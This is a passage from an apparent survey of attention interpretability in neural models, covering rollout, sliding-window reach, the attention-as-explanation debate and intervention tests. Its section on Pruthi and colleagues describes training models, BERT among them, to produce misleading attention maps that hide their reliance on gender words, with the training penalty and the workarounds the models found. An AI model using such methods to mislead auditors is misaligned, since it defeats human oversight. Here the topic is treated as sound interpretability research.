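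Methods that make different assumptions can disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide credit among inputs, cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement also limits what tests of rollout can establish, because the reference scores used in those tests are not ground truth either. Scores based on replacing a word with an unknown marker depend on how the model handles an unusual sentence, and scores based on gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. Researchers who publish a rollout figure should at least state how they combined the heads, what share they gave the residual stream and whether they removed the sink.

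### Long reach from short steps

Information can travel a long way even if every head attends only to nearby text. In a sliding-window layer with a window of W tokens, counting the current one, a position can draw on tokens up to W − 1 back. Those positions may have drawn on tokens another W − 1 back in the layer before, so after L layers the reach is

L(W − 1).

With a window of 4 and three layers, information can travel up to nine tokens. From position 1, it can reach position 4 in the first layer, position 7 in the second and position 10 in the third. A model with 40 sliding-window layers, a window of 1,024 tokens and no global layers could in principle draw on text 40,920 tokens back.

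This is an upper limit, and typical influence falls well short of it. If every head in that model spreads its weight evenly over its window, then under rollout half of each vector stays where it is and the other half comes from an average of 511.5 tokens back, so each layer adds about 256 tokens to the average distance. After 40 layers, the average is 10,230 tokens, a quarter of the limit, and less than 1% of the influence comes from more than 16,000 tokens back. Heads that attend selectively to the far end of the window could carry information further, but they would have to do so in layer after layer.

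Text such as the "60 days" clause in the rental contract can therefore have long-range influence even when every head has a short attention distance. Attention distance measures one step of the route that influence takes, so one has to follow the steps through the layers to find the length of the whole route.

The most direct evidence that short-range attention can add up to long-range influence over several layers comes from Yang and colleagues' study of video models. Their main model, V-JEPA, has 384 heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. They ranked the heads by average spatial attention distance and kept either the half with the shortest range or the half with the longest. Then they changed the central token of the input by 2% of its vector's length. Using 174 videos, they measured the response at the 52 tokens around the edge of the same 14 × 14 grid. The edge tokens responded more strongly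 with the long-range heads in early layers, but more strongly with the short-range heads in later layers.

The short-range heads also mattered for the model's performance. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and trained a simple classifier to recognise ten kinds of action from what remained. Accuracy fell by 43.6 percentage points when they removed the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range, but by only 34.3 points when they removed the quarter ranked as most important. They had estimated each head's importance by removing a random quarter of the heads in each of 3,000 trials and averaging the loss over the trials that included that head. Ranking heads individually evidently misses some of what short-range heads do together.

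Many of these heads didn't need to respond to the content of the video. When Yang and colleagues replaced the removed short-range heads' attention with fixed weights that depended only on relative position, the model regained 56% of the lost accuracy. Doing the same for the most important heads regained 27%. In the three other video models they tested, removing short-range heads also hurt action recognition about as much as removing important ones, or more. They ran the experiment with the changed central token only on V-JEPA.

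The result may not carry over to language models, partly because the distances in the patch grid are small compared with the depth of the network. The edge of the grid is about seven patches from the centre, so moving one patch in fewer than a third of the layers is enough to reach it. In a language model with 32 layers, reaching back 8,000 tokens would take steps of 250 tokens in every layer.

Averaging also loses less useful information in video than in text. Neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, so averaging over them preserves much of what a model needs to recognise an action. In text, the answer to a question about a contract may depend on the single token "60", and every position that passes it on has to keep it separate from everything else it holds. Fixed patterns seem unlikely to work as well for this kind of retrieval, since an induction head has to find "Sally"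 wherever it is. V-JEPA also has no causal mask, so information can spread in all directions and reach the edge by many parallel routes.

Ranking heads by average distance is also a problem because it counts diffuse heads as long-range. These heads, rather than distance itself, may explain some of the weak response from the long-range half. In a language model, heads with strong sinks would also land in the long-range half, and removing them would probably look harmless. A repeat of the experiment would therefore have to remove the sinks from the maps before ranking the heads, and separate the diffuse heads from the selective ones.

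## Whether attention weights explain an output

Correcting for value vectors and tracing information through the layers gives a better description of what a model computes. Since 2019, researchers have argued about a separate question, whether attention weights explain why a model gave a particular output.

Most of the early experiments used small recurrent classifiers instead of transformers, so they are now mainly of historical interest. A typical model read the text in both directions with an LSTM, a network that processes words one at a time and carries information from each word to the next. A single attention layer then gave each position one weight, and a classifier labelled the text from the weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs. Each text had only one row of weights, so it was clear which weights were supposed to explain the label.

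### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, highly weighted words should also score highly on other measures of importance. They used two such measures, gradients and the change in the output when a word is left out.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.44 means two measures put 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows averages for some of their tasks. For tasks with two classes, it covers only one.

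| Task | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and deletion | No LSTM: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Agreement was much better without an LSTM, when each vector that entered the attention layer held information from only one word.

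Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, moving them to other words should change it. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for a row of weights as different as possible from the original that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found very different rows that gave almost the same output. The main exception was hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic, where moving the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words are such strong evidence.

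In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that sort questions by topic or predict review ratings. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, but in most cases neither changed the class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing those with the highest weights first should change the class after few removals. Ranking the items by gradient often took fewer. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, texts where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients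 or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to hide what it uses. They chose words that a model needs for a task and added a penalty to its training:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the share of attention on the chosen words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when m is 0.9 and only 0.01 when m is 0.01, so training strongly pushes the model to shift attention to other words.

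One of their models was BERT, so this is the early experiment most relevant to transformers. They penalised the attention from BERT's classification marker to the chosen words, in whichever head that attention was highest.

| Task | Words to hide | Highest weight in any head, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a biography's subject | Pronouns | 99.7%, under 0.001% | 100%, 99.9% | 72.8% |
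| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The review | 96.2%, under 0.01% | 90.8%, 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 99.7%, under 0.001% | 97.2%, 97.1% | 95.0% |

The first two rows are the clearest, because accuracy drops so far without the hidden words that the model must still be using them. (In the third, it could lose the gender words altogether and still get 95% right.)

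Pruthi and colleagues traced how smaller models get around the penalty. An LSTM moves the information to neighbouring positions before attention is applied. A model with an LSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero. The accuracy of a model without an LSTM fell to about 50% in the same test. That model had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so even tiny weights carried enough information. The researchers did not trace the workaround in BERT.

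### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients but objected to Jain and Wallace's use of altered weights. The parameters that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so the weights can't be swapped freely after training. Jain and Wallace never showed that a trained model could produce their altered weights. They also searched separately for each text, which makes such weights easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. Finally, the existence of another explanation does not necessarily make the original one wrong.

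Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they trained models with all attention weights set equal to see whether a task needs attention. On the baseball and hockey posts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only fell from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped this task because weights that hardly affect performance can't be expected to explain much. This also weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, the correlation of 0.07, which comes from the same task.

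They retrained the model from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied a great deal on hospital records without diabetes, so an altered row that differs from the original is less surprising for those records.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete second LSTM, the adversary, to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Jain and Wallace altered the weights separately for each text, whereas the adversary has to produce its weights for every text from one set of parameters.

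They also tested whether the weights mark useful words. They took a simple model that processes each word separately and forced it to use weights from another source. The last three columns of this table show how well it did.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, even weights | Simple model, even weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
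| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights on all four tasks, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. On three of the four, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training that an adversary can't easily imitate.

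Their results also support the other side more than the paper's title suggests. On IMDb, the adversary whose weights guided the simple model had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original LSTM's. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale where the maximum of 0.693 means that two rows give weight to none of the same words. A properly trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, at least on this task.

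The guide test shows that the original LSTM's weights fall on words that are informative by themselves, but not what the LSTM relied on. The adversary's weights could accurately record which positions the adversary reads, since its LSTM can move information to those positions before attention. The simple model can't move information between positions, so it would fail with those weights whether or not they were accurate.

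### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "explanation". An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it convinces people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

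Pruthi and colleagues showed that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They gave three graduate students the predictions of LSTM models that sort biographies into physicians and surgeons, with words highlighted according to the attention weights. With ordinary weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, although that model also relied on gender. The students still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary scored 1.00, because they mostly fell on a single uninformative word.

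Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that several plausible explanations can exist, so finding a second one is no objection to the first. They agree that a second explanation is a problem for someone who wants the one faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs. But even a faithful account of a single run need not be unique in the way Jain and Wallace's test requires. Suppose a rental contract states the 60-day notice period in two places and a head attends to the first. Moving its attention to the second would leave the answer unchanged, but the original map would still correctly show where the head got its information. Jain and Wallace discuss this possibility and think a model should then highlight both places.

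A more modest position is that attention gives a partial explanation that should be tested. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes this view of a model that weighs the sentences of a legal case to predict which statutes apply. The paper removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks how the predictions change. This is a better test than asking readers whether the highlighted sentences seem relevant, because relevant sentences would look convincing even if the model hadn't used them.

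### Gradients as a yardstick

Weak agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are a good measure of importance. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. The comparison of six methods mentioned earlier found that other methods also disagree with each other. If attention agrees with one method but not another, the correlations can't show which method to believe. *Order in the Court* (2021), by Neely and colleagues, compared explanation methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. It concluded that agreement between methods should not be used as a test unless the right answer is known.

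This only partly answers the case against using attention weights as explanations. In Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with the weights, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. But gradients and deletion both measure how sensitive the output is to a change in the input, which attention weights don't, so some agreement between the two is expected.

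Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the difference exactly for a classifier with one attention layer. Let αₜ be the weight on word t, and let uₜ be the score that the classifier would give to that word's value vector alone. With one head, the output is the sum of all the αₜuₜ. A small change in the word's vector affects the output in two ways:

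- It changes the value vector, and with it uₜ. The effect on the output is proportional to αₜ.
- It changes the key, and with it the weight. The effect is proportional to αₜ times the difference between uₜ and the output, so a higher weight raises the output only if the word scores above the weighted average.

Both effects contain αₜ, which explains why gradients and weights agree to some extent in such a model. But both also depend on the values and the classifier, which an attention map leaves out. (Jain and Wallace blocked gradients from passing through the attention weights, so their measure excludes the effect through the key.)

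They derived a similar formula for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" marker and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. In long texts, a word's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between αₜuₜ and what the marker would contribute in the same place.

One of their examples is a review in which attention ranked "popular" as the most important word. Every other method they tried disagreed, and all the methods, including attention, gave "questionable" a high score. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "popular" has a weight of 0.06 and a value score of +0.1, while "questionable" has 0.05 and −2. Their contributions to the output are +0.006 and −0.10. If the marker contributes nothing, the two words' LIME scores are +0.009 and −0.15. Attention ranks "popular" slightly higher, although "questionable" affects the output far more and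 in the opposite direction. Attention weights can't show direction because they are never negative.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insight than the weights alone. Their criticism of raw weights is convincing for their model, but it doesn't make LIME faithful. The formula shows that a LIME score depends on the marker, which the person using LIME chooses. They also have little evidence for deeper models. In a transformer with six layers of six heads, they compared LIME scores with the average first-layer weights for one review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores.

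### Which arguments apply to transformers

The early models had one row of weights per text. BERT has 144 maps for each text, so anyone who says that attention explains its output must first choose a layer, a head and a row, or a way of combining them. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging the weights across heads can give a very different explanation from taking the largest weight.

Jain and Wallace's altered weights are weaker evidence when the model is a transformer. If someone changes one head's row and the output stays the same, other heads may have supplied the same information, and the residual stream carries other information forward. The change also alters the queries and keys in later layers, so the later maps change too unless the experimenter freezes them. This strengthens Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights cannot be chosen independently of the rest of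 the model. Different weights can still give a transformer head the same output when the text is long enough.

In both Jain and Wallace's and Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention was a much better guide to the output when no earlier step had mixed information from different words. In a transformer, each layer mixes this information before passing it to the next, so only the first layer resembles the favourable case.

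Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and argue that token-level explanations collapse in deeper layers. They compared the vector at each position with the original token's vector and found that cosine similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They give no figures, and lower similarity doesn't mean the token's identity is lost. A layer can rotate a vector without erasing what it encodes, and Brunner and colleagues could still recover most input tokens from BERT's final vectors.

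Pruthi and colleagues' result applies most directly to transformers, since they obtained it with BERT. A developer has to train the model to produce misleading maps, so the result is not evidence that ordinary models have them. But an auditor can't rule out that a model uses gender just because its heads put no weight on gender words.

Some of the tests are hard to repeat on large language models. Retraining from several random starting values, or training an adversary, costs too much for most researchers. Serrano and Smith warn that a change in the top prediction is too coarse a signal when a model chooses among a whole vocabulary, since almost anything might change it. Researchers can still make a single head's weights uniform, which would show whether that head's pattern matters before anyone tries to explain it.

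*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which attention failed to explain a language model's behaviour. The researchers told a model not to use a certain word, then measured attention at the position where it used or avoided the word. Among the prompts with the most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A reader who saw only the failures might have blamed them on the forbidden word receiving more attention than "Do not", but the same was true of the successes. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still have behaved differently.

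### Attention maps as a guide for a student model

A translation study from March 2026 is more favourable to attention. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared eight methods of estimating how much each source word matters for each word of the translation. Their idea was that a good map should help another model make the same translation:

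1. They gave a trained translation model, the teacher, a source sentence and its translation, and calculated a map with each method. The attention map was an average over all layers and heads.
2. They trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and used the maps to adjust the attention scores in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence.
3. They tested the student on new sentences, again with a map from the teacher for each one, and measured how closely its output matched the translation.

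The table shows German-to-English results for the most effective adjustment, which multiplied the student's scores by the map. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between two translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method behind the map | BLEU, human translations | BLEU, teacher's own translations |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
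| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |

Value zeroing tied with attention. It sets a token's value vector to zero, keeps the weights fixed and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. Random maps lowered the score on human translations to 23.0 and roughly diagonal maps to 21.6, so the gains come from the content of the maps. This is good evidence that attention maps contain usable information about which source words correspond to which translated words.

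The teacher had already been given the translation when the maps were calculated, so each map contains hints about the answer, and the large gains do not mean that the student became a better translator. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. The second column, which they present as a test of faithfulness, has the same problem because its maps come from the translation that the student has to reproduce. A map that encoded the whole translation would get a perfect score without explaining how the teacher produced it.

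The measure may also favour attention for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the maps. The better it could predict a method's top three source words, the more that method helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Maps that resemble what a transformer produces may be easier for a transformer to use. The choice of layer may also account for some of attention's lead over gradients. Most of the gradient maps came from the first layer, but the best one came from the encoder's last layer, while attention and value zeroing averaged over layers.

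The student doesn't use the maps as the teacher did, either. The maps link source words to translated words, but the student uses them in its encoder, where attention links source words to each other. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the maps into the student's cross-attention, which does link the two sentences, most of the maps made the student's translations worse. The researchers suspect that the student's translation diverges from the one the map was made for, so the map's columns no longer match the words.

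Attention's rank also depended on the teacher. With mBART, a larger multilingual model, multiplying the student's scores by attention maps raised the German score from 26.1 to 39.0, but value zeroing reached 51.4. The other three ways of combining attention maps with the student's scores gave slightly worse results than using no map. Much of mBART's attention goes to the last source token, which looks like an attention sink, so the comparison is worth repeating with the sink removed from the maps.

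An attention map can also be faithful to the teacher without being useful to a student. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent translation model learned to put 7.0% of its attention on the matching source words instead of 20.6%, while its BLEU score only fell from 24.4 to 23.7. Its maps would probably be poor guides for a student, although they would still correctly record where the model put its attention. The student's score can't show whether the teacher depends on the connections in its map, because testing that requires changing the teacher.

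## Testing a claim about context range by intervention

Testing whether a model depends on distant text requires changing that text, or the model's access to it, and checking whether the output changes. The table lists five procedures for doing this, from least to most demanding.

| Procedure | What it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten or alter the distant text | Whether the output depends on that text by any route | An equally large change to text that shouldn't matter |
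| Block chosen query-key connections | Whether the output depends on those connections | Blocking as many other connections in the same layers |
| Limit heads to a window | Whether those heads need distant text | Limiting as many other heads |
| Remove heads | Whether the output depends on those heads at all | Removing as many other heads |
| Copy activations between two inputs | Which part of the model carries the difference between the inputs | Copying from other heads or positions |

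### Shortening or altering the text

The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by 0.69 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) measured the perplexity of LSTM language models limited to the most recent tokens. Perplexity came within 1% to 2% of its value with unlimited text once the limit reached about 200 tokens.

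An average can hide rare but important uses of distant text. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which could read 8,192 tokens, on books. Overall perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. But about a tenth of the 220,000 test tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and predictions of those tokens kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens.

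In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. If the loss is in nats, the probability the model gave that token fell by a factor of more than 22,000. Averaged over 220,000 tokens, the same rise would add only 0.00005 to the loss.

More recent models also need little context for most predictions. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that still let the model predict the next token correctly and confidently. Counting only tokens that the model could predict correctly, 75% to 80% of predictions in texts of up to 7,000 tokens needed at most the last 96 tokens. When they required all the probabilities to stay close to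 those with the full text, many predictions needed much more context. Distant text can therefore affect a model's probabilities even when the model doesn't need it to predict the next token correctly.

Vakilian and colleagues masked the earlier text instead of deleting it, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. With either method, keeping the first few tokens in every version is useful because losing the attention sink disrupts the model separately from the loss of context.

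Altered text creates another problem. A model may do badly on shuffled words because it has never seen such text, even if it normally makes no use of their order. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, controlled for this by training a new model on each kind of altered text. They then calculated how much of the distant text's useful information the alteration had removed:

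share removed = (loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the text − loss with full text)

If the three losses are 3.01, 3.00 and 3.04, the alteration removed 0.01 / 0.04 = 25% of the information.

In one experiment, researchers altered 512 tokens of context and measured the effect on predictions 256 to 512 tokens later. Shuffling all the words removed 84% of the information the original text provided for prediction, but shuffling whole sentences removed only 14%. Replacing the text with an earlier part of the same document removed 69%, so the original text provided more than the topic.

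These are percentages of a small improvement, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens improved perplexity by only about 4%. This may be why *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) found that shuffling text more than 50 tokens away changed an already trained model's predictions almost not at all.

Retraining shows what a model could learn to use, which may differ from what an existing model uses, and it takes too much compute for most large models. Comparing two alterations of the same size is a control that requires less compute. Sun and colleagues deleted distant words that were about to appear again, and in a separate run deleted the same number of random words. Predictions of the repeated words got worse only when their earlier occurrences were deleted. Since both runs removed the same number of words, the damage to the text alone can't explain the difference.

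### Blocking connections

An attention knockout sets chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then shifts the blocked weight to the other tokens, as it does when a sink is removed, and the output may change because those tokens contribute more.

A good control blocks similar connections that shouldn't matter. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that may link a cultural item to the identity associated with it. It compares blocking that link with blocking the link between the item and an unrelated identity.

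*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) applies this control to a single head in Qwen3-14B, in a task where the model assigns codes to notes. The head attends to earlier mentions of a code similar to the right one. Blocking those mentions changed the model's preference between the two codes by a median of 0.25 nats, while blocking matched mentions of other codes changed it by 0.00. The effect was larger than the control's in all 92 notes. This is strong evidence that the head's effect depends on those positions. It does not show which information at those positions matters, and the paper treats that as a separate question.

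Researchers often block a connection in several layers at once. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses windows of four layers and, as a control, blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* uses windows of five layers and warns that the effect depends on which window and which part of the prompt the researcher chooses. Reporting every window tested is safer than reporting only the one with the largest effect.

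A small effect does not prove that the model ignored the blocked text. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered a vision-language model's accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. Tokens in between could still pass on the question's content, as in Gandikota and colleagues' panel task.

Blocking a different part of the route can have a much larger effect. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Blocking attention from the answer options to the passage lowered average accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5%, although the final position could still attend to the passage directly.

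Blocking every connection longer than 4,000 tokens tests whether the model needs long connections, but distant information can still arrive through several shorter ones. Cutting it off completely requires preventing all of the last 4,000 positions from attending to the distant text in every layer, which amounts to hiding that text.

### Adding weight instead of blocking it

If attention to certain tokens helps a model use its context, more attention to them might help further. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might relay information from earlier text. They added a fixed amount to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer. Adding 2 raised the average attention weight on them by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama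 3.2 1B.

This brought no consistent gain. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not reliably improve, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5.0 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.8 points at a distance of 15 tokens but lost 1.5 points at 40, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The results for each Llama model come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked that the weight had moved only at a distance of 5 tokens, so it may not have moved at 40 to 90 tokens, where they report no benefit. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by 7.4, so the reported rise of 16% to 24% in attention weight is surprisingly small unless these tokens already had roughly 80% of the weight. They also changed every head in the same way, so harm in some heads could have cancelled out a benefit in a few others.

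They also claim that how quickly attention decays with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. In their retrieval test, the model reads four facts about made-up names and then must rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The table compares the three models for which they report both measures.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-1.3B |
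|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average weight between 5 and 80 tokens back | 91.8% | 89.7% | 81.7% |
| Right name ranked first at 80 tokens | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

OPT has gentler decay than Llama and better retrieval, as one would expect if decay mattered. GPT-2 also fits, with the steepest decay and the worst retrieval. But Dangal and Shakya say that OPT's lead over Llama is the opposite of what decay would predict.

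Three models are too few to establish the opposite claim. Two unrelated rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of matching completely, and these models also differ in size, depth and position encoding. The results within OPT are better evidence for the original claim, since accuracy rises from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80 tokens although the average weight falls. But this comparison is also confounded, because moving the right fact further away changed the spacing between the facts.

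### Limiting heads to a window

Window mass, the share of a head's attention weight that falls on recent tokens, gives a testable prediction. If a head puts nearly all its weight on recent tokens, blocking its attention to earlier tokens should have little effect.

In April 2026, Ghaddar and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models. They ranked the heads, limited the most local ones to the last 1,024 tokens without retraining, and had the models find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They compared window mass with several other rankings and with their own method, BOSCH. BOSCH tries many combinations of heads, rather than relying on a ranking, and keeps those that preserve retrieval. The table shows retrieval scores out of 100 when different shares of the heads are limited.

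| How they chose the heads | 8B, 25% | 8B, 50% | 8B, 75% | 1.7B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads limited | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 92.7 |
| Window mass | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| Distance of the largest weight | 98.0 | 67.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Weight on repeated blocks of text | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Window mass, adjusted for effect on the loss | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 76.4 |
| Random whole layers | 45.9 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 38.0 |
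| Search (BOSCH) | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 78.3 |

On the 8B model, window mass is a reasonable guide to which 25% of the heads don't need distant text. It is less reliable for choosing 50% of the heads and fails at 75%. On the 1.7B model, it fails at 50%, where it does worse than choosing whole layers at random.

The score of 12.3 means the 1.7B model had lost almost all long-range retrieval. If the hidden facts are spread evenly through the texts, a model that can find only those in the last 1,024 tokens would score 25%, 12.5%, 6.3% and 3.1% at the four lengths tested, an average of 11.7%.

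Half the heads still had access to the whole text, so retrieval must have depended on some of the heads that window mass had ranked as local. Window mass makes heads that only occasionally fetch distant content look local and heads with strong sinks look global, so the ranking may have left full access to heads that used it mostly for the sink. (The limited heads also lost their view of the first token, which could have done some damage of its own.)

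Another possible cause is that heads which share keys and values had to switch together. In the 8B model, these heads come in groups of four, and Ghaddar and colleagues averaged the scores in each group. If one head has a window mass of 0.20 and the other three have 0.95, the group's average is 0.76, and the one long-range head may lose access to distant tokens because of the other three.

The adjusted version of window mass multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the loss responds to it and squares the result before adding up the distances. On the 1.7B model, this raised the score from 12.3 to 76.4, almost as high as the search's score, which suggests that the weights themselves are much of the problem.

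#### Why a head's role can shift

At 75%, however, the search did better than every ranking. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this to heads depending on each other, so a head's role can change once others lose access to distant text.

Suppose two heads can each retrieve the "60 days" clause from a rental contract. Limiting the range of either head does no harm because the other still retrieves the clause, but if both are limited, neither can. A ranking gives each head a single score, so it can't show that the model needs one of the two heads but not both. Limiting a head also changes the vectors that later layers receive, so heads in those layers may attend to different tokens.

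On the 8B model, 26% of the heads that BOSCH chose at 25% were missing from the set it chose at 50%, so a fixed ranking of heads is not enough. When Ghaddar and colleagues put the missing heads into the 50% set in place of randomly chosen members, the retrieval score fell from 90.3 to 79.5.

This supports their explanation, but the search had tuned the set as a whole, so almost any swap might have hurt performance. Swapping in other heads that the search had left out would be a useful control. Running the search twice at the same percentage would also show how much the selection varies by chance.

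Finding hidden facts is also a fairly easy test. Limiting the 8B model's most local quarter of heads, ranked by window mass, to nearby text lowered its retrieval score only from 99.1 to 95.8. The same limit lowered its score from 57.1 to 43.0 on LongBench, a broader set of tasks that includes summarising documents and answering questions about them. A claim that a head doesn't need distant text should therefore specify the task.

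These results also describe the models before further training. After training on another 2.5 billion tokens, the 8B model recovered almost all of its retrieval ability with 75% of its heads limited, if BOSCH or the adjusted ranking had chosen those heads. The drop before training therefore measures what the existing model depends on, but not how many global heads such a model needs.

### Removing heads

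Removing a head takes away everything it contributes, including content from nearby tokens. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model needed the head for distant text. One way to check this is to repeat the test with the evidence at different distances. If the head matters mainly for distant text, removing it should lower accuracy more as the evidence moves further away.

*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, November 2026) reports such a test. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, and they can attend in both directions. Jeon and Ham created 700 documents with blanks in the middle and the evidence needed to fill them about 5 to 300 tokens away. In each layer of LLaDA-8B, they ranked the heads by average attention distance and set the outputs of either the longest-range or the shortest-range quarter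 to zero.

Removing the long-range heads hurt accuracy more, and the gap grew as the evidence moved further away. Two other diffusion models showed a similar trend. Both versions of the model had lost a quarter of their heads, so general damage from the removal can't easily explain the difference.

The test still doesn't show what happens at thousands of tokens. It also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear whether the long-range heads matter more than most or the short-range heads matter less than most.

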